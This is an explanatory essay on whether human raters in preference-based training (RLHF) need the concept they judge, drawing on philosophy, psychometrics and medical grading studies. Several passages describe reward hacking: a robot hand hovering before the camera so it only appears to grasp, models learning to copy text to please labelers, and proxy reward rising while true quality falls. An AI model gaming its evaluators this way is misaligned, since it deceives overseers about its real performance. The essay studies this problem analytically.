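# Does preference feedback presuppose that the rater already has the concept being judged?

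## What would it be to rate something without having the concept?

Preference feedback trains AI systems on human choices. A person picks the better of two outputs, and the developer uses many such choices to adjust the system. This method is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is now one of several stages of training, used mainly for style and for preferences too subtle to put into numbers.

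Raters, the people who choose between answers, may be crowd workers, ordinary users or specialists. The criterion is the quality they judge by, such as helpfulness or honesty. A concept is what lets a person sort or order cases by a criterion for the right reasons. When a rater marks one answer as more honest than another, the developer takes the mark as evidence about honesty. This seems to assume that the rater has the concept of honesty, but it is less clear how much of the concept the rater needs.

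In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a one-legged virtual robot called Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. A person watched pairs of clips, each about a second and a half long, and picked the better one. Nobody demonstrated the movement or scored the attempts. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

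The raters could have written down what they wanted, though only roughly. OpenAI describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which is about right. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, the team reports spending two hours on its own formula, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the power in its joints and its backward drift. The formula worked, but the flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one produced from the comparisons.

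The researchers rated the backflip themselves, and they knew what a backflip was. So the experiment shows that feedback can work without a definition, but not that it can work without a concept. Christiano and colleagues never claimed the latter. They were interested in tasks where people can "recognize" the behavior they want without being able to perform it. For more routine tasks, they hired contractors and gave them written criteria (for Hopper's ordinary hopping task, movement to the right came first and height broke ties). The contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, because short clips often leave a newcomer unsure what the game is about.

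Brian Christian has suggested swapping "backflip" for something more nebulous, like "helpfulness" or "kindness". A columnist who quotes him in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* thinks this underestimates the challenge, since such notions depend far more on context. Truthfulness, for instance, must sometimes give way to privacy or someone's safety. Both writers are discussing what a machine can learn, but the swap also matters for the rater. Someone who can recognize a backflip on sight may not be able to recognize helpfulness or kindness that way.

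### From a choice to a trained system

In the backflip experiment, the rater could prefer the left clip, prefer the right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The researchers put full weight on the preferred clip, split the weight evenly for a tie, and dropped the pair if the rater couldn't tell. They also asked the Atari contractors to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused. The data therefore exclude the pairs that raters said they couldn't judge, and don't distinguish a guess from a considered choice.

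The stored choices then train a reward model, a neural network that scores a clip or a piece of text. Training adjusts the network until the items raters chose tend to score higher than those they passed over. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will choose one item over the other. The word "backflip" doesn't appear in this data, and if the raters had consistently rewarded height, the score would have come to measure height instead.

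In the last step, reinforcement learning, the system acts, the reward model scores the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours with that one hour of rating as feedback. The rater kept receiving new pairs during training, mostly ones for which several copies of the reward model gave differing predictions, so the comparisons kept up with the robot's progress.

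Developers train language models in much the same way. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, they first train a model to follow requests, then collect preferences and fit a reward model, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's score. Lambert cautions that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen. The rater has to pick an answer even when both are false.

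A rater can understand the criterion perfectly and still fail to convey it. *Preference Transformer*, a 2023 follow-up, trained Hopper to do a double backflip using 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately could not learn the trick, because a double backflip requires keeping count of rotations, but one that took the history of the movement into account could. Any human rater can count two rotations, so the obstacle was in the first reward model.

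Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was a random click. That is sensible for slips of attention, but it doesn't account for raters who err in the same direction every time.

### Liking and judging

Asking a rater which response they like is different from asking which is more honest. Lambert illustrates the first question with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. He contrasts them with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake in choosing between the poems.

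The distinction is at least as old as Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, which reports a philosophical view that every sentiment is right, because sentiment "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", whereas a judgment refers to some matter of fact and can be wrong about it. Hume objects that we would find it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton, so perhaps liking is open to criticism too. Still, a rater who prefers the second goldfish poem and says so has answered the question, even if the preference was formed on the spot. But a rater who is asked which of two replies is more honest, and picks the more warmly worded one, has sincerely answered a different question.

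"Which is better?" can mean either, and it is not always clear how raters have understood it. Lambert lists it as an open problem whether professional crowd workers follow their instructions or their own values. Following instructions can also go wrong. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the developers wanted good summaries but had only asked the labelers to ensure accuracy. The labelers preferred sentences copied from the source text, and the models learned to copy. This was hardly incompetence, since a copied sentence is about as accurate as a summary can get. The labelers applied the criterion they had, which was narrower than the one the developers had in mind.

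A rater who has the concept can still judge the wrong thing. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators surely knew what grasping was, but they misjudged depth. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene.

Honesty is a harder case than grasping, and some developers have treated it as one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness but did not focus explicitly on honesty, because they believed that techniques other than pure human feedback might train it better. They stated this working assumption in a footnote, and their models improved on honesty tests anyway.

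People who agree on a word may still apply it differently. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that critics disagree once they come to particulars, because they meant different things by those words. Raters will likewise agree that an honest answer is better than a dishonest one, but they may disagree about which answer is honest.

### Having part of a concept

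People usually have a concept only in part. They may be able to tell clear cases apart, such as a backflip and a fall, or to put cases in order, such as by saying which of two failed attempts came closer. They may also be able to give reasons, such as that the robot under-rotated or landed on its head. Someone who can do none of this may still know whom to ask, and accept correction from them. People often have some of these abilities without the others. For example, many people who watch diving on television can rank two dives but would struggle to explain the ranking.

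The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because some other speakers in his community could tell the two apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Most people who wear gold rings depend on it when they call them gold, since they couldn't test the metal themselves.

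If Putnam were a rater shown photographs of the two trees and asked which is the elm, he would understand the question as well as anyone, but he couldn't tell. His linguistic community fixes what "elm" means when he uses the word, but that doesn't give him a botanist's ability to recognize one. He could guess, go by a conspicuous feature such as the tree's size, or ask a botanist if the task allowed it.

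Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes someone who has more of the concept. A patient has had arthritis for years and holds many true beliefs about it, such as that it stiffens the joints, comes in various kinds and is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh instead. His reaction matters to the case because it shows that he had been trying all along to use the word as his community uses it.

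Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and saying the same words, in a community where doctors apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. There he would have made no mistake, and his thoughts would not have been about arthritis in our sense. So what he thinks depends partly on the people around him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that philosophers commonly rejected this view at first, but few still denied it by the early twenty-first century.

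Burge's patient would be a useful but misleading rater. He might do as well as most people on pairs of cases about aching fingers and ankles, but he would confidently misjudge cases about thighs, and he would make the same mistake a week later.

### Three versions of the presupposition

The terms reliability and validity, from measurement theory, help separate the ways such raters fail. Reliability is how consistent judgments are, within one rater or between raters, and validity is how well they track the quality they are meant to measure. A shopper might judge which of two avocados is riper by how dark the skin is. This works well for Hass avocados, which darken as they ripen, but Fuerte avocados stay green. Offered a ripe Fuerte and a hard Hass that has begun to darken, the shopper will choose the Hass every time, as will everyone else who goes by color. These choices are as reliable as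 those between two Hass avocados, but they aren't valid, because the darker avocado is no longer the riper one.

Disagreement can also mislead, because raters who disagree may each be detecting something real. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from the same barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both. When the barrel is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but much harder to vindicate. People who rate honesty seldom have a comparable way to check their judgments.

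The claim that preference feedback presupposes the concept can then mean any of three things:

1. Without the concept, no meaningful answer is possible. The rater can press a button, but the press expresses no view about the criterion.
2. Without the concept, answers are about something else. The rater judges by a proxy, an easily seen feature such as length or neatness, and may do so very consistently.
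3. Without the concept, answers are only less reliable. They lean the right way on average, with more scatter than an expert's.

The claim that no meaningful answer is possible resembles a principle disputed in philosophy. According to *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor*, Gareth Evans accepted and Putnam rejected a "principle of discrimination", which says, roughly, that people cannot think about a thing unless they can tell it from other things. If Evans is right, a rater who cannot pick out honest answers has not fully grasped the question. Putnam and Burge make this hard to believe as a general rule, but their arguments defend only the rater's understanding of the question. A rater who cannot recognize elms may understand a question about elms and still only be able to guess the answer.

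A developer would need a different remedy for each of the three claims. If answers are merely less reliable, more raters will help, because their errors will tend to cancel. If raters are judging by a shared proxy, adding more of them only trains the reward model more firmly on the proxy. If they have no view at all, the honest course is to let them answer "can't tell" and record that answer. The same rater may also need different remedies in different cases. More opinions would make the arthritis patient's judgments about fingers more reliable, but adding patients who share his mistake would not correct his judgment about the thigh.

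## Does a comparison need a category, or only a dimension?

The patient with the sore thigh was wrong about what counts as arthritis. That mistake wouldn't have mattered if his doctor had asked only which of his hands was worse. Similarly, most people can say which of two men is balder without having decided how little hair makes a man bald.

"Bald" marks a category, a class with a boundary that each man falls inside or outside. "Balder" refers to a dimension, along which men run from less to more bald whether or not there is a boundary. Someone needs the category to sort men into the bald and the rest, but only the dimension to rank them. Raters giving preference feedback rank two answers at a time, so their task may be much less demanding than classification.

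A dimension is enough only for criteria that come in degrees. Being prime doesn't come in degrees. 97 is prime and 91 is not, since it is 7 times 13, but someone who doesn't know what primes are gets no help from seeing the two numbers together. The validity of a proof doesn't come in degrees either. Helpfulness and harmfulness do, and honesty mostly does.

### Differences and levels

People also seem to be better at judging differences than levels. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), a briefing from the English exam board AQA, gives the example that few people could guess a stranger's height correctly, but almost anyone could say which of two strangers was taller. AQA credits this idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, although *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, his 1927 paper behind the method, is mostly about how to turn many comparisons into a scale.

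The psychologist Donald Laming later made a bolder claim: "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another" (quoted in Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022, *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*). On this view, an examiner who marks a single essay is comparing it with something else, such as an essay she remembers. Showing her two essays at once only determines what she compares each one with.

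The laboratory evidence comes largely from simple sounds and sights. In a typical experiment, a listener hears tones of different pitch, one at a time, and identifies each by its number in the set. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of such work. Listeners almost never confuse two neighboring tones when those are the only two in the set, but they often do when the set is larger. Spacing the tones more widely barely helps. In one experiment, listeners made much the same errors whether the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz or from 363 to 652. Their answers were also biased toward the tone they had just heard.

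Stewart and colleagues explain all this by supposing that listeners judge each tone only by its distance from the previous one. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two experiments that are evidence against this explanation. Both sides accept that people are bad at naming single tones, but they disagree about the mental process involved. Something similar may be true of judging people. *Is It All Relative?*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, found that ratings of job performance and personality were more valid when raters compared a person with others than when they rated the person on a scale.

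There is a reasonable case that comparing is easier. But these experiments tested people only on dimensions they already had, since anyone who can hear has the dimension of pitch and anyone who can see has the dimension of height. They don't show what a rater who lacks the dimension can do.

### Doctors who draw the line in different places

Retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the eye, can blind babies born too early. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye have become abnormally wide and twisted. A doctor can judge whether an eye belongs in that category, or compare two eyes along a dimension by judging which is worse.

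In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues asked six experts to classify 34 images as plus, pre-plus or normal. They also asked them to compare the images in pairs and say which showed the more severe disease. Each expert had at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease and five publications on it. The researchers used the comparisons to rank the images separately for each expert with the Elo method, which chess organizations use to rate players from their wins and losses.

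The experts agreed poorly about the labels. Their average weighted kappa was 0.27, and for one pair of experts it was only 0.06. On this statistic, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their rankings were much more alike, with an average correlation of 0.84 and none below 0.74.

These two figures exaggerate the contrast because they measure different things. Suppose one doctor labels the worst five eyes "plus" and another labels the worst fifteen "plus", though both would rank all 34 in the same order. They disagree about ten labels, which lowers kappa, but their rankings correlate perfectly because the correlation doesn't depend on where each doctor sets the cutoff.

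This seems to be roughly what happened. In a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues had eight experts classify images and found that each kept to their own cut points, with some consistently needing to see more abnormality than others before they would say "plus". When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked the images by the average of the experts' labels, they got nearly the same order as they had from the pairs, with a correlation of 0.92, so the labels already contained the order even though the experts didn't share a boundary.

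The boundary also shifts over time. In a third paper under the same title, Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017) compared how experts classified the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The 2016 group gave 30 of the 34 a higher average grade, but the two groups' rankings by severity correlated at 0.94. The same image could therefore be labeled pre-plus in 2007 and plus in 2016. Partly because experts' cut points differ, *SmartPlus*, a more recent computer method, scores each image on a continuous scale instead of giving it a label.

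The boundary is still necessary. A doctor has to decide whether to treat the baby, and she can't do that from a ranking alone. Preference feedback has the same gap, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful enough to withhold.

The study also doesn't show that someone without the concept could have done the ranking. These experts had been looking at such eyes for a decade or more. For a larger set of 100 images, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues included less experienced graders, two of whom weren't physicians, and the rankings correlated at 0.97 on average. That is encouraging, but the larger set was probably easier. In the companion study, experts matched the reference diagnosis for 80 to 94% of the images in a set of 100, compared with 29 to 79% in a set of 34. The less experienced graders also worked with images of this kind, so presumably somebody had told them what to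 look for.

### Pupils as examiners

In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon studied raters further from expertise, 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 from three English schools. They judged 24 answers that children elsewhere had written to a test question on sorting fractions. The pupils had no training in assessment and no mark scheme, only a slip of paper with the correct order.

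The researchers randomly split the pupils into two groups. One group of 76 saw the answers in pairs and chose which showed the "better understanding of fractions". The other 81 saw one answer at a time and rated it on a slider from 0, for the worst possible answer, to 100, for the best possible.

When pupils compared answers, the three schools produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.86. When pupils used the slider, the average correlation was −0.02, so one school's marks did not help predict another's. The pupils' rankings from comparison also had a correlation of 0.85 with those of eight mathematics educators, while their slider marks had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of an expert who used the same slider.

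This result is stranger than the one about eyes. Differences in strictness can't explain it, because the researchers averaged the marks within each school, and most pupils marked most of the answers. A strict pupil would have lowered the marks of nearly all the answers together, without changing their order. If each pupil had known the right order and started from a different point on the scale, the averages should have recovered that order, as they did with the doctors' labels, but they didn't. The pupils seem to have been able to tell which of two answers was better when they saw both together, but mostly unable to when they didn't.

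Jones and Wheadon say that comparison used an ability the pupils already had and did not improve their judgment itself. The expert did much better with the slider, giving marks that correlated at 0.70 with the ranking the eight educators had produced by comparing. One expert is weak evidence, but a firmer grasp of the subject may help most when there is nothing on the screen to compare with.

The experiment had limits. The schools left out their lowest mathematics classes, and the researchers let pupils talk to their neighbors as they judged. Jones and Wheadon also stress that they included the slider as a control and wouldn't recommend it to a teacher. Still, the method had already worked for undergraduates judging calculus answers, and other evidence suggests that written criteria matter less than many educationists suppose. An earlier review, which Jones and Wheadon discuss, found that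 students' overall marks correlated with their tutors' about as well without criteria (0.72 on average) as with them (0.77). The average correlation was lower, at 0.53, when students marked each criterion separately and added up the results. But this method also brought students' average marks closest to their tutors', so Jones and Wheadon call the evidence equivocal.

The pupils had no list of criteria, but they knew which dimension they were judging. They had studied fractions themselves, and the instructions told them to look for understanding. Jones and Wheadon acknowledge that their method assumes judges can recognize the quality they are looking for, even if nobody has defined it.

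### Whether agreement is enough

Some advocates go further and hold that comparison is valid by its nature. They argue that the best evidence that one piece of work is more creative than another is that many judges agree it is. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument, and they aren't convinced, because it relies on the judges being experts and its supporters rarely say what makes someone an expert. Some supporters also propose discarding judges who diverge too far from the rest, which comes close to defining an expert as someone who agrees with the others.

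In the most telling case they cite, a study by McMahon and Jones, students and teachers judged reports on a chemistry experiment by comparing them. Both groups produced highly reliable scales, at 0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers, but the students gave priority to factual recall and the teachers to scientific explanation. The reliability figures alone would have given no reason to trust the teachers more, and a very slight reason to trust them less.

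Thurstone's account allows for this. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he explains that the judgments his law describes have no external standard of correctness. The proportions in the law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", so shoppers who all judged avocados by color would produce a very consistent scale.

Laming also offers little support for relying on comparison. Kelly and colleagues point out that people who quote his remark about comparison usually omit his further point that such judgments "are little better than ordinal". He thought people were better at comparing things than at judging them singly, but he did not think they were good at it. He believed that without an objective basis for comparison, people cannot resist even the slightest suggestion from others. He concluded that universities should set questions that can be marked objectively.

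Long samples are also harder to compare. A person can take in two samples of handwriting almost at a glance, but not two essays. By the end of the second essay, the judge is comparing it with a memory of the first, and may fall back on a private standard of what a good essay is like, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Many answers from AI systems are closer to essays in this respect.

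### Better in what respect?

The doctors, the pupils and even the chemistry students all had something to compare by. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that every comparison requires a covering consideration, which is the respect in which one thing is better or worse than the other. Philosophy may be better than pushpin, a simple children's game, as a way of gaining understanding, and worse as a way of relaxing. If someone said philosophy was better but meant it in no respect at all, no one could assess the claim.

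Thurstone's method requires the same condition. He writes that before anyone compares anything, someone must specify what they are to judge, and it must be something "about which we can think 'more' or 'less'". Baldness shows why this specification is needed. If one man has thin hair all over and another has a thick fringe around a bare crown, which of them is balder depends on whether the rater considers the number of hairs or the area of bare scalp.

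Chang argues in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that things that bear value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways of comparing them than philosophers have usually recognized. But she separates incomparability from noncomparability, where the consideration used to compare things doesn't apply to them. For example, a fried egg is neither tastier nor less tasty than the number nine, because numbers have no taste. A rater might meet a milder case when asked which of two lullabies is more accurate.

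On Chang's view, then, "which is better?" is incomplete because it leaves out the respect in which the answers are being compared. If the developer doesn't specify one, each rater has to, and one may have accuracy in mind while another has friendliness. "Which is more honest?" is complete, but to use it, a rater needs some grasp of what makes one answer more honest than another.

Chang allows that a covering consideration may have no name, so a rater can meet her condition without being able to say what the consideration is. The pupils met it without being able to write a mark scheme, and so did the people who recognized a better backflip without being able to specify a backflip.

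Kant seems at first to require even less of the person judging. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he argues that a person who calls a rose beautiful isn't applying a determinate concept. No list of features could prove to a doubter that the rose is beautiful. The judgment rests on a feeling of pleasure, which Kant traces to a free play between imagination and understanding. But it is more than a report of liking, because the person expects everyone else to agree and thinks that those who don't are missing something.

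If Kant is right, a judgment can be about more than the judge's own liking even if it isn't based on a rule. This would help preference feedback about poems, because a rater could say that one of the two goldfish poems is better, and mean more than "I like it", without being able to give any principle from which this follows.

It helps less with other criteria. Kant's example is a judgment about one rose, but somebody who compares two roses for beauty is still comparing them in a particular respect. So Chang could accept most of what Kant says about taste and add that beauty is the covering consideration, whether or not anyone can define it. Even Kant, to explain how people can argue about taste, says that their judgments refer to an indeterminate concept, one that can't serve as a premise in a proof.

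Kant also describes a kind of beauty that depends on a determinate concept. One can find a flower beautiful without knowing what flowers are for, but to find a building beautiful as a church, one has to know what a church ought to be. An answer to somebody's question is more like the church, because it has a purpose. Honesty, moreover, isn't a matter of taste. Kant's account may well be enough for judging which of two poems is better, but to judge which of two answers is more honest, the rater needs what Chang says they need.

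### Learning a concept by comparing

People sometimes notice what matters about two things by comparing them, whereas the discussion so far assumes that the rater brings the dimension to the task. The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Laura Namy tested this idea in 1999 with four-year-olds. An experimenter showed a child a picture of a familiar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which of two other pictures had the same name. One showed something that looked like the first object but was a different kind of thing, and the other showed something that looked different but was the same kind.

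In one set of pictures, Gentner and Namy showed children a bicycle and had them choose between a pair of glasses, which also consists of two circles joined in the middle, and a skateboard, which is also for riding. Children who saw only the bicycle tended to go by looks and choose the glasses. Children who saw a bicycle and a tricycle side by side, with the same made-up name for both, were more likely to choose the skateboard.

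The tricycle matters to the experiment because it also looks rather like a pair of glasses. If the children had merely been adding up resemblances, this second example should have made them more likely to choose the glasses. Gentner and Namy concluded that the children had matched the two objects part by part and noticed what they had in common besides their shapes.

So by comparing examples, a child can come to grasp a category that wasn't guiding their choices before. A rater who works through several hundred pairs might likewise begin to notice differences they missed at first. This counts against the idea that a rater must have the whole concept before starting.

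But the children had more help than raters usually get. The experimenter knew the category, chose two good examples of it and gave both the same name, so the children had reason to look for something in common. Two AI answers may differ in honesty, tone and length at once, and nothing in the pair shows the rater which difference to notice. The rater will probably form some concept, but it may not be the developer's. The children also had to find what two things shared, whereas a rater has to say which of two things has more of some quality, so the benefit may not carry over.

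### What is left of the presupposition

Raters don't need a category to make a comparison. The eye doctors disagreed about where plus disease begins but agreed on how to rank the eyes, and the pupils judged fractions well without written criteria. So raters can answer meaningfully without the concept, if having the concept means being able to define it or say where it stops applying.

For some raters, lacking a concept only makes their answers less reliable. They have a rough grasp of the right dimension and err in both directions. This isn't true of all raters, because the students who judged the chemistry reports were as reliable as the teachers but were looking for something else.

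Preference feedback about honesty presupposes that the rater has the concept of honesty only in the sense that they can tell more honest answers from less honest ones. A rater who can't do this, and who doesn't simply guess, must be comparing the answers in some other respect. This is a much smaller requirement than the word "concept" suggests. Most adults meet it for everyday cases of honesty, but it is less clear how many meet it for a long answer about tax law or organic chemistry.

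## How would a missing concept show up in comparison data?

When a developer asks a hundred people which of two answers about tax law is more honest, she sees their choices but not how they made them. If some raters couldn't tell which answer was more honest, she would have to find that out from the choices.

Whether someone can detect a missing concept in comparison data depends on how the raters judged without it. They may have partly guessed, which adds noise. They may have judged by a proxy such as length. Their standard may have changed over weeks of rating, or different raters may have taken "honest" to mean different things. Psychologists and developers use two formulas to turn choices into scores, and we can use these to work out how each failure affects the data.

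### Two formulas for a choice

Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions won't always pick the same one. He supposed that each sample makes a slightly better or worse impression each time, and that these impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve. The person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version of his law, which he called Case V, all samples scatter equally and neither impression affects the other. The probability of picking A over B is then

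P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (√2 σ))

Here μA and μB are the typical impressions that A and B make on the scale being judged, and σ is the standard deviation of each one's impressions. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The √2 appears because both impressions vary, and the difference between two independent quantities with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²), or σ√2. If A is better than B by one σ, the person picks A 76% of the time. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

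Reward models use the Bradley-Terry form, which is very similar:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The scores of the two answers are rA and rB, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Lambert explains that developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

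Bradley-Terry has no σ in this form because its scores are already scaled by it. Doubling σ in Thurstone's formula has the same effect as halving every difference between answers. So if raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, we can't tell from the split alone whether the answers were close or the raters were vague.

### What each failure does to the formula

The simplest failure is noise, which means a rater with a vague grasp of honesty has a large σ. Suppose answer A is more honest than answer B by one unit. The rater picks A 76% of the time if σ is 1, 64% if σ is 2, and 56% if σ is 5. As σ grows, the choices approach a coin toss, but they never favor the less honest answer on average.

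This is why more data helps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if the errors follow the same distribution for every answer, and there are enough comparisons, the fitted scores put the answers in the right order. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't send training in the wrong direction. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement in a model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as training may move the model far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore increases the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Bradley-Terry noise makes comparisons less useful by changing the constant in this rule, but the improvement still grows at the same rate.

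If raters judge honesty by a proxy such as length, the formula still holds, but μA and μB stand for the answers' lengths instead of their honesty. The spread σ may even shrink because length is easier to see than honesty, which is one reason novices can be highly consistent. A developer who checks how well the formula fits will not find a problem.

A good fit is weak evidence in any case. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's scale, Revelle runs the program on 100 random orderings and gets a practically perfect fit, "even though the data are meaningless". This happens because random orderings split every pair about evenly, as a scale predicts when all items have the same value.

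Drift is a change in how much weight a rater gives to different features. Suppose a rater's idea of helpfulness combines accuracy and warmth. Answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and answer B scores 6 and 7. In March the rater gives accuracy 80% of the weight, so A scores 7.0 overall and B scores 6.2. By June accuracy gets half the weight, so A scores 5.5 and B scores 6.5. With σ at 1, the rater picks A 71% of the time in March and 24% of the time in June. If the developer pools equal numbers of choices from both months, A wins 48% of them. The pooled choices look like those of a rater with almost no preference, even though this rater clearly preferred A in March and B in June.

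A shifted boundary, like the one for plus disease, has no such effect. Suppose the rater calls any answer above 6.0 helpful in March and later raises the threshold to 6.5, keeping the same weights. B is no longer labeled helpful, but A still beats B by 0.8, and both formulas use only that difference. Comparisons therefore protect the developer from a shifted boundary, but not from a change of weights.

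With mixed meanings, each rater has a scale, but the scales differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Thurstone saw this risk, and thought it safe to pool a group's judgments provided that the group wasn't "split in some curious way" for or against particular elements of what they were judging. In his 1929 essay *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, he stated the assumption behind this, that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object.

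When raters understand a word differently, their disagreement can look exactly like noise. If 60 out of 100 raters read "helpful" as informative and 40 read it as supportive, they will split 60 to 40 whenever the more informative answer is the less supportive one. A hundred raters who all read it as informative, but pick the more informative answer only 60% of the time, will on average split the same way. But these noisy raters would often change their answers if asked again, while the first group wouldn't.

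### A hundred and one raters

Suppose a developer collects 101 judgments on each pair and goes with the majority. The mathematical case for this goes back to the first jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are all equally likely to be right, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises toward certainty as the group grows.

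If 101 raters each choose correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, about 61 of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs only 51, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 101 raters all choose the longer answer, and that the longer answer is more helpful in 70% of pairs. The raters agree on every pair, and their majority vote is right 70% of the time. Each rater alone is also right 70% of the time, so adding more raters like them would not improve accuracy.

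Unanimity might make a developer suspicious, but raters who share a proxy can still disagree. Suppose the proxy matches the right answer in 70% of pairs, and each rater follows it in 75% of pairs and slips in the rest, independently of the others. Each rater is then right 60% of the time (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25), like the raters in the first group. Because the slips are independent, the majority in a group of 101 follows the proxy almost every time and is still right only 70% of the time.

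Two of these raters make the same choice in 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 52% for two of the independent raters (0.60² + 0.40²). A developer who picked the group with higher agreement would get a majority that is right 70% of the time instead of 98%.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this result. They imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, and if it misleads ten of them, it will probably mislead the eleventh. Adding jurors cancels out individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. For the raters, the proxy takes the place of the evidence, and that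 probability is 70%.

Raters can lose independence by sharing a concept as well as by sharing a proxy. The Stanford entry lists shared concepts among the common causes of voters' errors, so raters who have all learned the same slightly mistaken concept of honesty will make the same mistakes.

### How training lowers the 70%

The figure of 70% describes the answers the model gave before training. Suppose these answers produce two kinds of pairs. In 60% of pairs, one answer is a stub and the other is complete, and the longer answer is more helpful nine times out of ten. In the remaining 40%, both answers are complete and the longer one is often just padded, so it is more helpful only four times out of ten. Altogether, the longer answer is more helpful in 70% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4).

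Because the raters always pick the longer answer, training rewards length and the model writes fewer stubs. The longer answer is better in 90% of pairs with a stub and 40% of pairs without one. When only 20% of pairs include a stub, the longer answer is better in 50% of all pairs (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). When no stubs are left, that falls to 40%, and the developer would get more correct labels by reversing every judgment. The raters still judge the same way and agree on every pair.

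In this example, the easy cases, where the proxy worked, disappear because the model has learned from them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) allows for this in its definition of a proxy, which has to correlate with the true reward only on the starting model's behavior. On other behavior, the two can diverge without limit. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive in the usual way, but a system trained to maximize average speed does worse than typical human drivers.

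Researchers usually study the effect by replacing the human raters with a "gold" model, whose scores they treat as the truth. They then train a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the proxy's score kept rising as training moved the language model further from its starting point, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A penalty for straying too far, a common safeguard, didn't measurably improve the gold score that the language model could reach at a given distance.

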